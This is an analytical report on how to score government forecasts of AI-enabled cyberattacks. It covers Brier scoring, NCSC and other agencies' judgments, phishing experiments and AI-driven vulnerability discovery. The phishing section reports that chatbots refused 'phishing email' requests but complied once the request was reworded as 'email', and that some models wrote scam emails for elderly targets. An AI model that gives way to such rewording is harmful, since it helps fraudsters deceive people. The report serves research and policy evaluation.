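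### The Brier score and calibration

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist who proposed it in 1950, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

B = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores. Answering 50% to every question, which takes no knowledge, always scores 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher average would have done better by answering that way.

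Some papers, such as *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), use a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. On that scale, answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. Comparing these scores directly with scores on the 0-to-1 scale makes the forecasters scored from 0 to 2 look twice as bad as they were.

Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If "almost certain" stands for 97.5%, a forecast that proves right scores 0.0006 and one that proves wrong scores 0.95. An agency that makes 20 such forecasts and gets one wrong averages about 0.05, nearly all of it from the one mistake.

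An analyst also gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she actually believes. If she believes an event has a 30% chance and reports 30%, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21. If she exaggerates to 50% to get attention, or plays the risk down to 10%, her expected score worsens to 0.25. Statisticians call a formula with this property a proper scoring rule.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated agency gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. *Calibeating* (2022) describes two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One correctly predicts rain or no rain each day, while the other always puts the chance at 50%. Both are well calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has 0.25. The first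 forecaster also has discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

An official range such as 25–35% leaves f uncertain. The scorer can calculate the score at the bottom, middle and top of the range and publish all three. With enough forecasts, the scorer can instead collect every event the agency called "unlikely" and check whether between 25% and 35% of them happened, which doesn't require choosing a single number. Any score that does use a single number must use the same one for every "unlikely". Otherwise the scorer could improve the agency's score by reading "unlikely" as 35% when the event happens and as 25% when it doesn't.

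Ambiguous outcomes are harder to score. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest recording them as fractions, such as 0.5 if the event is as likely as not to have occurred. But a 30% forecast would then score (0.3 − 0.5)², or 0.04, which is better than its score for a clear yes or a clear no. So an agency could improve its average by writing forecasts that nobody can settle. It is safer to leave ambiguous outcomes out of the average and publish how many there were.

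### A worked example

In May 2025 the NCSC judged that the "development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" was "unlikely to 2027". This is easier to score than most judgments in the assessment because it forecasts a discrete event, with a yardstick word ("unlikely") and a date. The resolution rule must still settle several questions that the wording leaves open.

"Development" might mean building such an attack, perhaps in a laboratory, or using one on a real victim. "Fully automated" might or might not allow a person to choose the target. The NCSC doesn't define "advanced". In the next sentence of the assessment, it says that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop", so it seems to have meant attacks in which no skilled person has to step in.

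A reasonable rule would count the event as having happened if, by the deadline, AI has carried out every stage of an intrusion into a real organisation, from reconnaissance to theft or damage, with no human making decisions after the target was chosen. The attack must also have required skills that most criminals lack, and a government agency, the victim or a company with direct access to the evidence must have published the technical details. A more lenient rule would accept a successful demonstration on a cyber range, and a stricter one would also require the AI to choose the target.

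| Number used for "unlikely" | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 35% | 0.42 | 0.12 |

The choice of number within the range affects the NCSC's score much less than the outcome does. If the event happens, any number in the range scores worse than the 0.25 that a 50% guess would get, and better if it doesn't. The deadline could matter more than the choice of number, since an attack in spring 2027 would count only on the looser reading of "to 2027".

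A score of 0.49 would not prove that the analysts had reasoned badly, nor would 0.09 prove that they had reasoned well, because events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten.

### Comparing one agency with another

Brier scores depend on how predictable the subject is. Friedman and Zeckhauser compare forecasting a coin toss with forecasting whether the top card of a shuffled pack is an ace. The best possible forecast for the coin is 50%, which always scores 0.25. The best for the ace is one in 13, which scores about 0.07 on average. The card forecaster scores much better without being more skilled. Similarly, an agency that writes only that AI will "almost certainly" give attackers some help will outscore one that tries to say when the first fully automated attack will come.

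A fair comparison therefore needs forecasts of the same event, over the same period, made at about the same date. The date matters because the technology changes fast. An agency writing in November 2026 could draw on 18 months of incidents and new AI models that the NCSC's analysts could not have seen in May 2025. If that agency rates automated attacks as more likely than the NCSC did and proves right, it may simply have had more evidence.

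Forecasts also tend to become less accurate the further ahead they look. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) looked at geopolitical forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders, and accuracy fell faster with time on the subjects where expertise gave no advantage. No one yet knows whether expertise gives an advantage in forecasting AI-assisted hacking.

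Agencies also define attacks differently. One agency's "AI-enabled attack" may include a phishing email written with a chatbot, while the NCSC's "fully automated, end-to-end" attack excludes nearly everything that criminals do with AI. When two agencies have no matching forecasts, a scorer can still compare each agency's forecasts with a simple benchmark, such as the assumption that last year's trend will continue.

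### What earlier studies of intelligence forecasts found

In the 1960s, Abbot Smith, an American intelligence official, tried to calculate a "batting average" for US national estimates by counting the right and wrong judgments. Smith reports in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* that this "proved to be impossible". Later researchers have had more success, partly because they scored probabilities instead of sorting judgments into right and wrong.

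The best-known study, *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), examined reports on the Middle East and Africa that 15 Canadian government analysts wrote between 2005 and 2011. In the internal versions, the analysts put a number beside most of their forecasts, such as 9 out of 10 for "almost certain". The finished reports did not include these numbers.

The reports contained 3,881 judgments. About 15% were conditional forecasts and another 25% explained past or current events, which left 2,315 unconditional forecasts. The analysts had given numerical probabilities for 1,943 of them. The others used words such as "could" or "might", which the unit considered too vague to convert to numbers. Two experts from outside the unit then judged whether the forecast events had happened. They found a clear yes or no in 80% of cases, and after a few more exclusions Mandel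 and Barnes had 1,514 forecasts to score.

The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of these forecasts. Their average Brier score was 0.074, while giving the events' overall frequency as the forecast every time would have scored 0.24. The analysts were mostly too cautious, and their probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of about 13 percentage points. Moving each forecast one step towards 0 or 100% on their own scale, for example from 75% to 90%, would have cut the gap to less than 5 points. Leaving out the unclear cases made little difference. The average score was 0.090 with partial or unknown outcomes included as fractions, and 0.097 with the vaguely worded forecasts counted as 50%.

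Tetlock and Mellers (2014) warned in *Judging political judgment* against reading too much into this. Their research group had won a large forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, and its best teams had done about as well as the Canadians over similar periods. But 96% of the Canadian forecasts covered less than a year, and more than half scored 0 or 0.01, which suggests many of the questions were easy. Experts rated the questions' difficulty afterwards, when a question may look easier than it was.

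Mandel and Barnes (2017) answered part of this criticism in a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*. They collected 3,622 forecasts and could convert the probability words to numbers in 2,013 of them. The analysts were again accurate but too cautious, and their key judgements were as good as their other forecasts. If easy questions explained the good results, the key judgements should have done worse. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, add that the forecasts lose much of their accuracy when readers interpret the probability words for themselves.

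Results from elsewhere are worse. The 99 American forecasts that Stastny and Lehner studied were poorly calibrated overall, with too much confidence on some subjects and too little on others. The Dutch trainees had an average Brier score of 0.185. Manger and van der Weide could use only 105 of their 248 reports, mainly because 92 of the others described a situation without predicting anything. The trainees were much better at predicting that something would not happen than that it would. When they gave an event an even chance, it happened only 28% of the time, so they often seem to have used "50-50" to mean "I don't know".

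The worst results come from a survey of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO members and partner countries. Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports that statements the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time. Some officials answered in words, and the statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. The average Brier score was 0.280, and most officials would have done better by answering 50% every time. Two minutes of reading about overconfidence improved the average score from 0.291 to 0.274.

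Friedman also gave half the participants a question and the other half its opposite, for example whether ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram or the other way round. The two average probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they came to 110%. People tend to overrate the probability of whichever statement they are shown. That could affect judgments on AI, because governments nearly always assess whether AI will help attackers rather than whether it will fail to.

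The Canadian analysts had their drafts reviewed by managers and often by colleagues, and knew they would have to defend them, whereas the officials in the survey gave quick, intuitive answers. A published threat assessment is closer to the Canadian case. But the NCSC's AI forecasts look about two years ahead and concern a technology with a short history, so they are probably harder to get right than most of the Canadian forecasts.

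### Objections to scoring, and replies

A successful warning can make a forecast look wrong. If the NCSC warns that attackers will exploit unpatched systems and the owners then install the patches, there may be fewer attacks than it predicted. This is a serious problem for forecasts of harm, but a much smaller one for forecasts of what attackers will be able to do, because a British warning doesn't stop a foreign state from building a tool. The claim that a warning prevented attacks can be partly tested by checking whether owners started patching faster after the agency published it.

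Some intelligence officials and scholars object to judging assessments by their accuracy, because the purpose of an assessment is to help people make decisions. Friedman and Zeckhauser agree that accuracy is only one part of an assessment's value. An agency that points out a disaster nobody had thought of has done something useful even if the disaster never happens. Tetlock and Mellers add that the Brier score treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad, although the public does not. An analyst whose only mistake was failing to predict a third world war would still get an excellent score.

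But the cost of being wrong should affect the decision, not the probability. A company with a 10% chance of losing £10 million can justify spending up to £1 million to remove the risk. If the agency inflates the 10% to 40% to be safe, the company may spend £4 million, with no way of knowing that this is too much. Parts of the British government already measure accuracy. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes an internal tournament in which civil servants and intelligence professionals forecast geopolitical events and check how accurate they were.

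The classified version of an assessment may also include a narrower range, a confidence rating or a definition that the published version lacks. A score based on the published text could therefore be unfair to the analysts, which is a good reason not to treat it as a verdict on them. The score still measures the published text, which was all that businesses and the public had to act on.

An agency can always defend a failed forecast by arguing that the event almost happened, or that it will happen soon. Tetlock and Mellers accept that either defence may be right. Their example is a question about whether a Chinese and a Japanese crew will have a fatal clash in the East China Sea by a certain date. If the date passes without one, forecasters who gave a high probability may still have understood the danger better than those who gave a low one. A resolution rule can't be used to tell which group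 did in a single case, but an agency that has to use this defence repeatedly is probably overestimating the danger.

Calibration is hard to judge from a small number of forecasts. If an agency makes five "almost certain" forecasts and each has a 95% chance of coming true, all five will come true about 77% of the time. If the agency is badly overconfident and the real chance is only 80%, it will still get all five right about 33% of the time. A perfect record on five forecasts is therefore only modest evidence of good calibration. These figures also assume that the forecasts are independent, but most judgments on AI depend on how fast the same few models improve. If those models improve faster or slower than expected, a whole set of forecasts could turn out right or wrong together.

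## Were the agencies right that phishing and reconnaissance would gain first?

In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would help attackers "primarily" with social engineering. One of its key judgements was that AI helps with reconnaissance too, "almost certainly making both more effective, efficient, and harder to detect". The NCSC also thought it "highly likely" that AI would help attackers pick out the most valuable files to steal. It expected AI to help much less with writing malware or moving around inside a network. Other agencies published similar views over the next two years, but most described what attackers were already doing, which is easier to get right than a forecast.

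### The judgment, agency by agency

Germany's view appeared three months later, in BSI's *How is AI changing the cyber threat landscape?* (2024). The agency saw malicious use mainly in social engineering and in writing malicious code, and it warned of phishing of "unprecedented quality", according to heise online's *BSI*. Much of its concern was that attackers can now write good phishing messages in foreign languages they barely know, as the industry network Silicon Saxony summarises the agency's view. The BSI named malicious code alongside phishing, while the NCSC expected AI to give organised criminals only "minimal uplift" with malicious code.

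In October 2024 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wrote that criminals and state hackers were "almost certainly" using large language models to improve social engineering. It mentioned personalised phishing emails and deepfakes of trusted people. It also judged that well-resourced states were "very likely" using AI to find patterns and people of interest in bulk data. Its main forecast was that the threat from fraud would keep growing for two years, partly because criminals can use chatbots to write convincing phishing emails.

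Singapore's CSA forecast in its report on 2023 that AI techniques "will likely increase the chances of targets falling for the lure", as quoted in Connected to India's *Singapore cyber-crime trend*. ENISA's 2025 report put AI-supported campaigns at more than 80% of the social engineering observed worldwide.

According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the US and Australian agencies and their Five Eyes partners said in a joint statement that they expect reconnaissance, social engineering and malware creation to become faster, more scalable and more effective. The statement doesn't give an order for these gains, so it can't confirm that phishing would come before malware.

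By May 2025 the NCSC judged that attackers were "almost certainly already using AI" for reconnaissance, social engineering and processing stolen data. It now expected the most significant development to come from finding and exploiting software flaws.

These judgments are less independent than they look because the Five Eyes agencies share intelligence. The NCSC also takes expert input from international partners, and the Canadian assessment describes the alliance as tracking threats together. All five agencies could have based their judgments on the same intercepted conversation between criminals, and readers could not tell. Their agreement should therefore count as closer to one opinion than to five.

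Germany and Singapore are outside the alliance, but their analysts could try the same chatbots and read the same research. Anyone could see in 2023 that ChatGPT wrote fluent emails, so the agencies would probably have agreed without consulting one another. Their agreement suggests that the judgment was reasonable, but it isn't evidence that attackers deceived more people.

### The NCSC's uplift table

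The NCSC's January 2024 table is more specific than any of these statements because it grades each activity for each group of attackers. The grades cover the following two years, and "uplift" ranks above "moderate uplift".

| Activity | Novices: less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists | Capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Highly capable states |
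|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Uplift | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift |
| Social engineering, including phishing and passwords | Significant uplift (from low base) | Uplift | Uplift |
| Tools such as malware and exploits | Moderate uplift (from low base) | Minimal uplift | Realistic possibility of uplift |
| Lateral movement | No uplift | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

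Social engineering has the highest grade in every column of the NCSC's table, but for the two more skilled groups exfiltration ties with it and ranks above reconnaissance. The usual summary, that phishing and reconnaissance gain first, therefore fits the NCSC's key judgement better than its table. The NCSC expected AI to improve exfiltration because it can summarise large amounts of data quickly, which would help a thief find contracts and medical records among millions of files on a server.

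The phrase "from low base" explains why novices gain most in phishing. A novice with poor English might send the same clumsy message to thousands of people, and a chatbot fixes the English at once. An intelligence service already employs linguists and people who research targets, so AI saves it time but improves its messages much less.

Two cells use terms outside the NCSC's own scale. "No uplift" is clear, but "realistic possibility of uplift" gives a probability instead of a size, so it would be equally correct whether the most capable states gained a lot from AI-written exploits or only a little.

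The row on tools also conflicts with the text of the assessment. The NCSC wrote that any limited uplift in developing malware and exploits would "highly likely" go only to already capable attackers, but in the table it gave novices more uplift than organised criminals. Both can be true if novices buy tools that others have developed. The NCSC did expect capable groups to sell such tools, but it didn't include this explanation in the table.

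### Why deception and research came first

Language models could write convincing text well before they could reliably carry out a long series of technical steps. The NCSC noted in January 2024 that AI could already produce lure documents without the translation and grammar mistakes that often reveal phishing.

Errors also matter less at this stage of an attack. Someone who sends 10,000 phishing emails can still succeed if 9,990 of them are ignored, but a failed exploit may crash the target machine and alert its owner, and one wrong command inside a network can end the intrusion.

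Phishing and research on people don't require access to the target's network either. Staff pages, social media profiles and published papers are public, so an AI model can read them without the target noticing. For lateral movement, the model would have to react to an unfamiliar network while defenders may be watching.

Safeguards on commercial models are weak here too. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) built a tool to send phishing emails tailored to individuals. They found that most models refused to write a "phishing email" but complied when asked for an "email", and that none refused to research a target. A good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intention, so a company that blocked such text would also block ordinary business letters.

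### Do AI-written messages fool more people?

The early experiments had mixed results. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which phishing emails written by people deceived participants more often than those written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Bethany and colleagues then ran their own test on about 9,000 staff and student workers at a large university. The test imitated lateral phishing, in which the attacker writes from a colleague's hijacked account. The AI-written emails worked as well as those by communications professionals, and significantly better when the message referred to current events. But communications professionals don't normally deceive people, so they may be easier to match than experienced fraudsters.

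Heiding and colleagues compared AI with people who knew how to write phishing emails. They recruited 101 people, mostly through flyers and mailing lists at universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups and recorded who clicked on a link.

| Group | Email | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Existing spam, adapted to get past filters | 12% |
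| Human experts | One email for the whole group, offering research work | 54% |
| AI alone | Individual emails based on the AI's research on each person | 54% |
| AI with human checks | The same, with corrections where needed | 56% |

AI matched the experts, but the comparison is rough. Each group had about 25 people, so the margin of error on the difference between AI and the experts is about 28 percentage points. The AI also personalised each email, while the experts wrote one email for everyone. An expert who spent half an hour on each recipient might have done better. Only 60 of the 101 participants showed any activity after signing up, so some may never have seen their email, and the rates among those who did could be higher in every group.

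The result fits the NCSC's idea of a low base. A novice who could previously send only generic spam would go from a 12% click rate to 54%, while an expert would gain almost no clicks but would save time. When the researchers did the work by hand for four targets, they needed about 34 minutes per target, including 10 minutes to write the email. The automated version cost about four cents per email. At those rates, 1,000 targets would take about 560 hours by hand or cost about $40 with automation.

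These tests used models that are now at least two years old, so they are weak evidence of how persuasive current models are. More recent studies don't provide the missing evidence, because they often lack a human comparison or don't measure clicks.

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on a link. No group received human-written emails, so nobody can tell whether AI made any difference. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful.

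The study is better evidence of how little skill an attacker needs. Meta's chatbot wrote one of the emails, an offer of free coffee, in response to a request that stated the goal as "scam users for money". In 240 tests of six models from 2025, four models complied with at least 70% of requests in one or more categories. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5 were the most resistant.

The 11% can't be compared with the 54% from the earlier study either, because what an email is about strongly affects how many people click. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers sent eight versions of an imitation phishing email to a total of 7,225 undergraduates. The version that threatened their course registration drew clicks from 37.3% of recipients, compared with an average of 13.3% across all eight. A fair test of AI would need the same lure and similar recipients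 in both groups.

Two studies from 2026 record what people say about phishing messages rather than whether they click. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* asks participants how suspicious AI-written and real phishing emails look, because deceiving real targets would raise ethical concerns. *Engineered Persuasion* tests AI-written messages with four levels of workplace detail and asks people whether they would open the link. People who know the phishing is simulated may behave differently when they are busy at work, so neither study can show how often real attacks succeed.

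AI may have a bigger advantage in long conversations than in single emails. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 people exchanged messages for a week with two partners they believed were human, one of which was an AI model. They trusted the AI more, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human. That is only about ten people against four, but an advantage in conversation would matter because it is the labor-intensive part of romance fraud, which now relies on workers, some of them trafficked, who each manage dozens of chats.

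### Are the messages harder to detect?

The NCSC's claim about detection is harder to support than its claim about efficiency. AI removes the bad grammar that used to help readers spot phishing, but defenders can use AI too. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate 381 emails, and it flagged 97% of the 363 phishing emails, most of which AI had written. It flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails, but that is a small sample. A filter that wrongly flagged 15% of real mail, which no company would accept, would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting all 18 right.

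The NCSC went further in the body of its 2024 assessment, writing that AI would make it difficult for everyone, whatever their knowledge of security, to tell whether an email or a password reset request was genuine. It used no probability word for this and didn't define "difficult". The experiments can't show whether it was right, because people who didn't click may have recognised the fraud, lost interest or never opened the email.

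### Reconnaissance and stolen data

There is much less evidence on reconnaissance than on phishing. Heiding and colleagues' tool searched the web for each participant, read two to five sources and wrote a profile of the person's work, interests and colleagues. The profile was accurate and useful in 88% of cases. In 8% the tool found the right person but little information, and in 4% it described someone else. Gathering the same information by hand took more than 23 minutes per person.

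The tool's task was easier than many attackers' would be. Participants had given the researchers their affiliation and field of work, which helped it identify people with common names, and university researchers publish a lot about themselves. A hospital's night-shift technician would probably be harder to profile. Still, the tool ran on GPT-4o, an ordinary commercial model, without special training. The NCSC had expected a lack of data to be the main barrier to automating reconnaissance on a large scale, and it seems to have overestimated that barrier for research on people.

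Reconnaissance also includes searching for vulnerable devices, and the profiles of academics don't test the NCSC's forecast about that. The NCSC thought AI was "highly likely" to make the search quicker and more precise, which would leave owners less time to install updates.

The sorting of stolen data is even harder to observe. A victim may notice that files have left the network but can't see what the thief does with them. The British and Canadian judgments on this may rest on good secret intelligence, but outsiders can't check them.

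### Voice and video impersonation

The best-known case of video impersonation became public within weeks of the NCSC's first assessment. In February 2024, Hong Kong police said a finance employee had transferred about US$25 million after a video call in which the other participants were deepfakes of senior colleagues. The engineering company Arup later confirmed that it was the victim. The case shows that the method can work against a large company, but not how common such thefts are.

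Broader fraud figures don't show that AI has increased fraud either. Heiding and Lermen cite US consumer protection data showing that people aged 60 and over reported more than four times as many high-loss impersonation scams in 2024 as in 2020. But the increase began before cheap voice cloning was widespread, and the total includes scams by callers who used their own voices. Showing that AI caused the increase would require cases in which investigators had examined a recording or seized the software.

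### AI in use and victims caught

Attackers can use AI in most of their messages without deceiving more people. AI may only save them time, or filters may stop the extra messages they send. Singapore is a useful case because its agency has both checked phishing emails for signs of AI use and counted reported phishing attempts.

For 2023, CSA and its partners ran detection software on 40 real phishing emails and found signs of AI in at least five, according to The Star's *13% of phishing scams analysed likely to be AI-generated* (2024). With so few emails, the true share could have been from about 5% to 26% even if the software made no mistakes, and CSA warned that no such tool was completely reliable. Clyde & Co's *CSA’s Singapore Cyber Landscape 2024/2025 Report* (2025) gives the share for 2024 as 12%. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) took this to mean that attackers' use of AI was still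 "nascent". The number of attempts for 2025 comes from Fintech News Singapore. The 2023 number below is calculated from the 49% rise that Clyde & Co report for 2024, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Year | Phishing attempts reported to CSA | Sampled emails with signs of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 4,100 | 13% |
| 2024 | Over 6,100 | 12% |
| 2025 | About 4,800 | – |

Reported attempts rose by half while the AI share hardly changed. They then fell by 21% in a year when attackers were using authentic-looking AI-generated lures, according to Fintech News Singapore. Yet CSA's *Singapore Cyber Landscape 2025/2026* (2026) names the spread of AI as a key driver of the threat. Reports may have fallen because there was less phishing, or because AI made phishing harder to recognise, in which case the number of victims may have risen. Counts of reported attempts can't show which explanation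 is right.

Canadian fraud losses are closer to a measure of harm, and they don't follow the spread of chatbots. According to the Cyber Centre, losses rose 38% in 2022, from C$383 million to C$530 million, almost all of it before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. In 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT, they rose only 7%, to C$567 million. Criminals may have needed longer to adopt the technology, so these figures don't rule out an effect from AI. But fraud can grow quickly without chatbots, so a rise in later years would not by itself be evidence that AI was responsible.

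Global counts have the same weakness. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, recorded 1,003,924 phishing attacks in the first quarter of 2025, a figure cited in *Engineered Persuasion*. The total doesn't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't, and it doesn't count the people who were fooled.

### The outcome

The NCSC's key judgement on phishing and reconnaissance has no date of its own, so the fairest deadline is the end of the assessment's two-year period, 24 January 2026. A lenient rule would count the judgement as correct if two conditions were met by then. First, a controlled study must have shown AI matching skilled people at phishing while saving most of the work, including the research on targets. Second, agencies both inside and outside the Five Eyes must have reported that real attackers were using AI for social engineering.

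Under this rule the judgment **came true**, with a Brier score of 0.0006. Heiding and colleagues met the first condition in December 2024, and the Canadian and German agencies had already met the second. The NCSC deserves only modest credit, because chatbots were already writing good emails when it made the judgment.

A strict rule would require evidence that real attackers' phishing and reconnaissance had each become more effective, more efficient and harder to detect. Under that rule, **nobody can determine the answer**, mainly because of the claim about detection and the lack of evidence on how attackers research their targets.

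| Narrower claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| AI makes phishing cheaper to produce | Came true |
| AI makes novices' phishing more effective | Came true in experiments |
| AI makes experts' phishing more effective | Cannot be determined |
| AI speeds up research on people | Came true in one experiment |
| AI speeds up the search for vulnerable devices | Cannot be determined from these studies |
| AI makes stolen data more useful to attackers | Cannot be determined from public evidence |
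| AI makes people more likely to fall for phishing (CSA) | Cannot be determined outside experiments |

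## What did the agencies expect on zero-day discovery, and what happened?

In January 2024 the NCSC was much more cautious about how AI would help attackers with software flaws than with phishing. It judged that AI was "likely" to help with vulnerability research (the search for unreported flaws) and with writing exploits. But it expected both to keep relying on human experts, so any uplift would be limited and would "highly likely" go only to attackers who were already capable. In May 2025 it judged that the most significant AI development in cyber security would "highly likely" come from vulnerability research and exploit development.

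### From a limited gain to the main danger

In 2024 the NCSC thought attackers were "unlikely" to achieve advanced uses of AI before 2025, because these would require good training data, money and people skilled in both AI and hacking. It was more worried about known vulnerabilities. Attackers were already taking less time to exploit a flaw after its fix came out, and the NCSC thought AI was "highly likely" to shorten that time further by helping them find unpatched devices.

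In May 2025 the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that AI would improve the discovery and exploitation of zero-days up to 2027 for skilled attackers who could adapt AI models or build their own. It was more confident about known vulnerabilities, saying AI would "almost certainly" make attackers in general better at exploiting them by 2027. The NCSC said the time between disclosure and exploitation had already "shrunk to days" and that AI would "almost certainly" reduce it further.

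Most other agencies wrote little about AI and software flaws until 2026. Germany's BSI and Canada's Cyber Centre concentrated on social engineering in 2024. ENISA and France's ANSSI covered exploited flaws at length, but as a record of the past year. The US intelligence agencies' 2025 assessment gave no probability for AI-assisted discovery of flaws.

That changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws. In June, the Five Eyes statement *The AI shift in cyber risk*, signed by the US and Australian agencies, warned that AI was shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation. A day later, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) wrote in its own statement that defenders' time to respond had fallen, in some cases, "from days or weeks to hours".

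| Date | Agency | Judgment on AI and software flaws | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | NCSC | Limited uplift in finding and exploiting flaws, for capable attackers | Forecast, two years |
| April 2024 | BSI | Main uses are social engineering and malicious code | Mostly present |
| October 2024 | Cyber Centre | Main uses are social engineering and analysis of bulk data | Mostly present |
| May 2025 | NCSC | Better zero-day discovery for skilled attackers; faster exploitation of known flaws | Forecast, to 2027 |
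| June 2026 | Five Eyes agencies | Less time between discovery and exploitation | Present |
| June 2026 | Cyber Centre | Models help attackers find and exploit flaws much faster | Present |
| 2026 | NCSC NZ | Attackers increasingly use AI to find and exploit flaws, including zero-days | Present |
| November 2026 | NCSC | AI-assisted discovery "could" let attackers strike before owners patch | No probability |

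Between its 2024 and 2025 forecasts, the NCSC moved software flaws from well behind social engineering to first place. The two forecast periods overlap by more than eight months, so the agency changed its mind rather than just forecasting a later period.

The NCSC said "days" and the Cyber Centre said "hours" probably because they wrote at different times and described different things. The Cyber Centre wrote 13 months later, after Mythos Preview. It described how long defenders have to respond in the worst cases, while the NCSC described the usual time between disclosure and exploitation.

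The statements from New Zealand and the UK are harder to reconcile. In guidance on frontier AI and vulnerabilities, New Zealand's NCSC counts zero-days among the flaws that attackers increasingly use AI to discover and exploit. The UK's cyber agency wrote in late November 2026 that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Both could be accurate, because the UK statement refers to reported incidents involving one type of AI tool, while New Zealand's describes a general trend. But a company deciding whether to worry about zero-days would get opposite impressions from them.

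### Four different claims

When an official warns that AI helps attackers with vulnerabilities, the warning can mean any of four things:

- **AI finds flaws.** A model reads or tests software and identifies a weakness that nobody has reported. Many such weaknesses turn out to be harmless in practice.
- **AI writes working exploits.** This is harder, because modern systems have defences that stop most flaws from being useful on their own. Taking over a computer through its browser usually requires several flaws in sequence.
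- **Attackers use AI-found zero-days on real victims.** They need a motive and a target that runs the vulnerable software, as well as the exploit.
- **Attackers exploit known flaws sooner after a fix comes out.** No discovery is necessary, since the fix itself shows where the flaw was.

The agencies often don't separate finding zero-days from exploiting known flaws. The NCSC's May 2025 assessment uses a single abbreviation, VRED, for vulnerability research and exploit development. In April 2026 its chief executive, Richard Horne, said that frontier AI was enabling the discovery and exploitation of "existing vulnerabilities at scale", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’*. Every vulnerability exists before someone finds it, so "existing" could refer to zero-days, to unpatched known flaws or to both. The IT Nerd (2026), in *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will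 likely target critical infrastructure by 2028*, summarises a November 2026 warning that attackers could strike before organisations deploy patches. That warning is also ambiguous, because a patch that hasn't been deployed may not exist yet or may have been available for a year.

### Finding flaws

AI systems began finding real flaws in widely used software within a year of the NCSC's first assessment. In November 2024 Google announced that Big Sleep, its AI agent for vulnerability research, had found a previously unknown memory flaw in SQLite, a database engine built into phones and browsers. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release. In July 2025 Google reported that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw that attackers already knew about and were preparing to use.

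The AI Cyber Challenge tested such systems more systematically. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran this two-year competition for programs that find and repair flaws without human help. In the final, in August 2025, the teams' programs found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied 11 repairs. The average cost was about $152 per task. Finding planted flaws is little evidence of how the programs would do on code that experts have already searched for years, so the 18 unplanted flaws are the more important result.

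Ordinary models were much weaker at the time. The security company Forescout found in 2025 that 55% of the AI models it tested failed basic vulnerability research tasks. When it repeated the tests about a year later, every model passed. Its researchers also found four zero-days in OpenNDS, a program that manages log-ins to public wi-fi, including one they had missed when examining the code by hand.

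Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of putting it on general sale, so that they could secure their software first. NCSC NZ writes that Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in major operating systems and web browsers. According to a guest commentary for RUSI, Mythos Preview reportedly helped to identify 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, whereas earlier testing with Anthropic's Claude Opus had found 22.

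The number of flaws found depends not only on a model's ability but also on how long researchers run it, how much of the code they cover and how they count related bugs, so the rise from 22 flaws to 271 doesn't show that Mythos was twelve times as good at finding them. Severity matters too, and although 14 of the 22 earlier flaws were highly severe, the severity of the 271 was not public. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and judged the practical gain in finding flaws unclear. It was more confident about exploitation, where it found a real jump.

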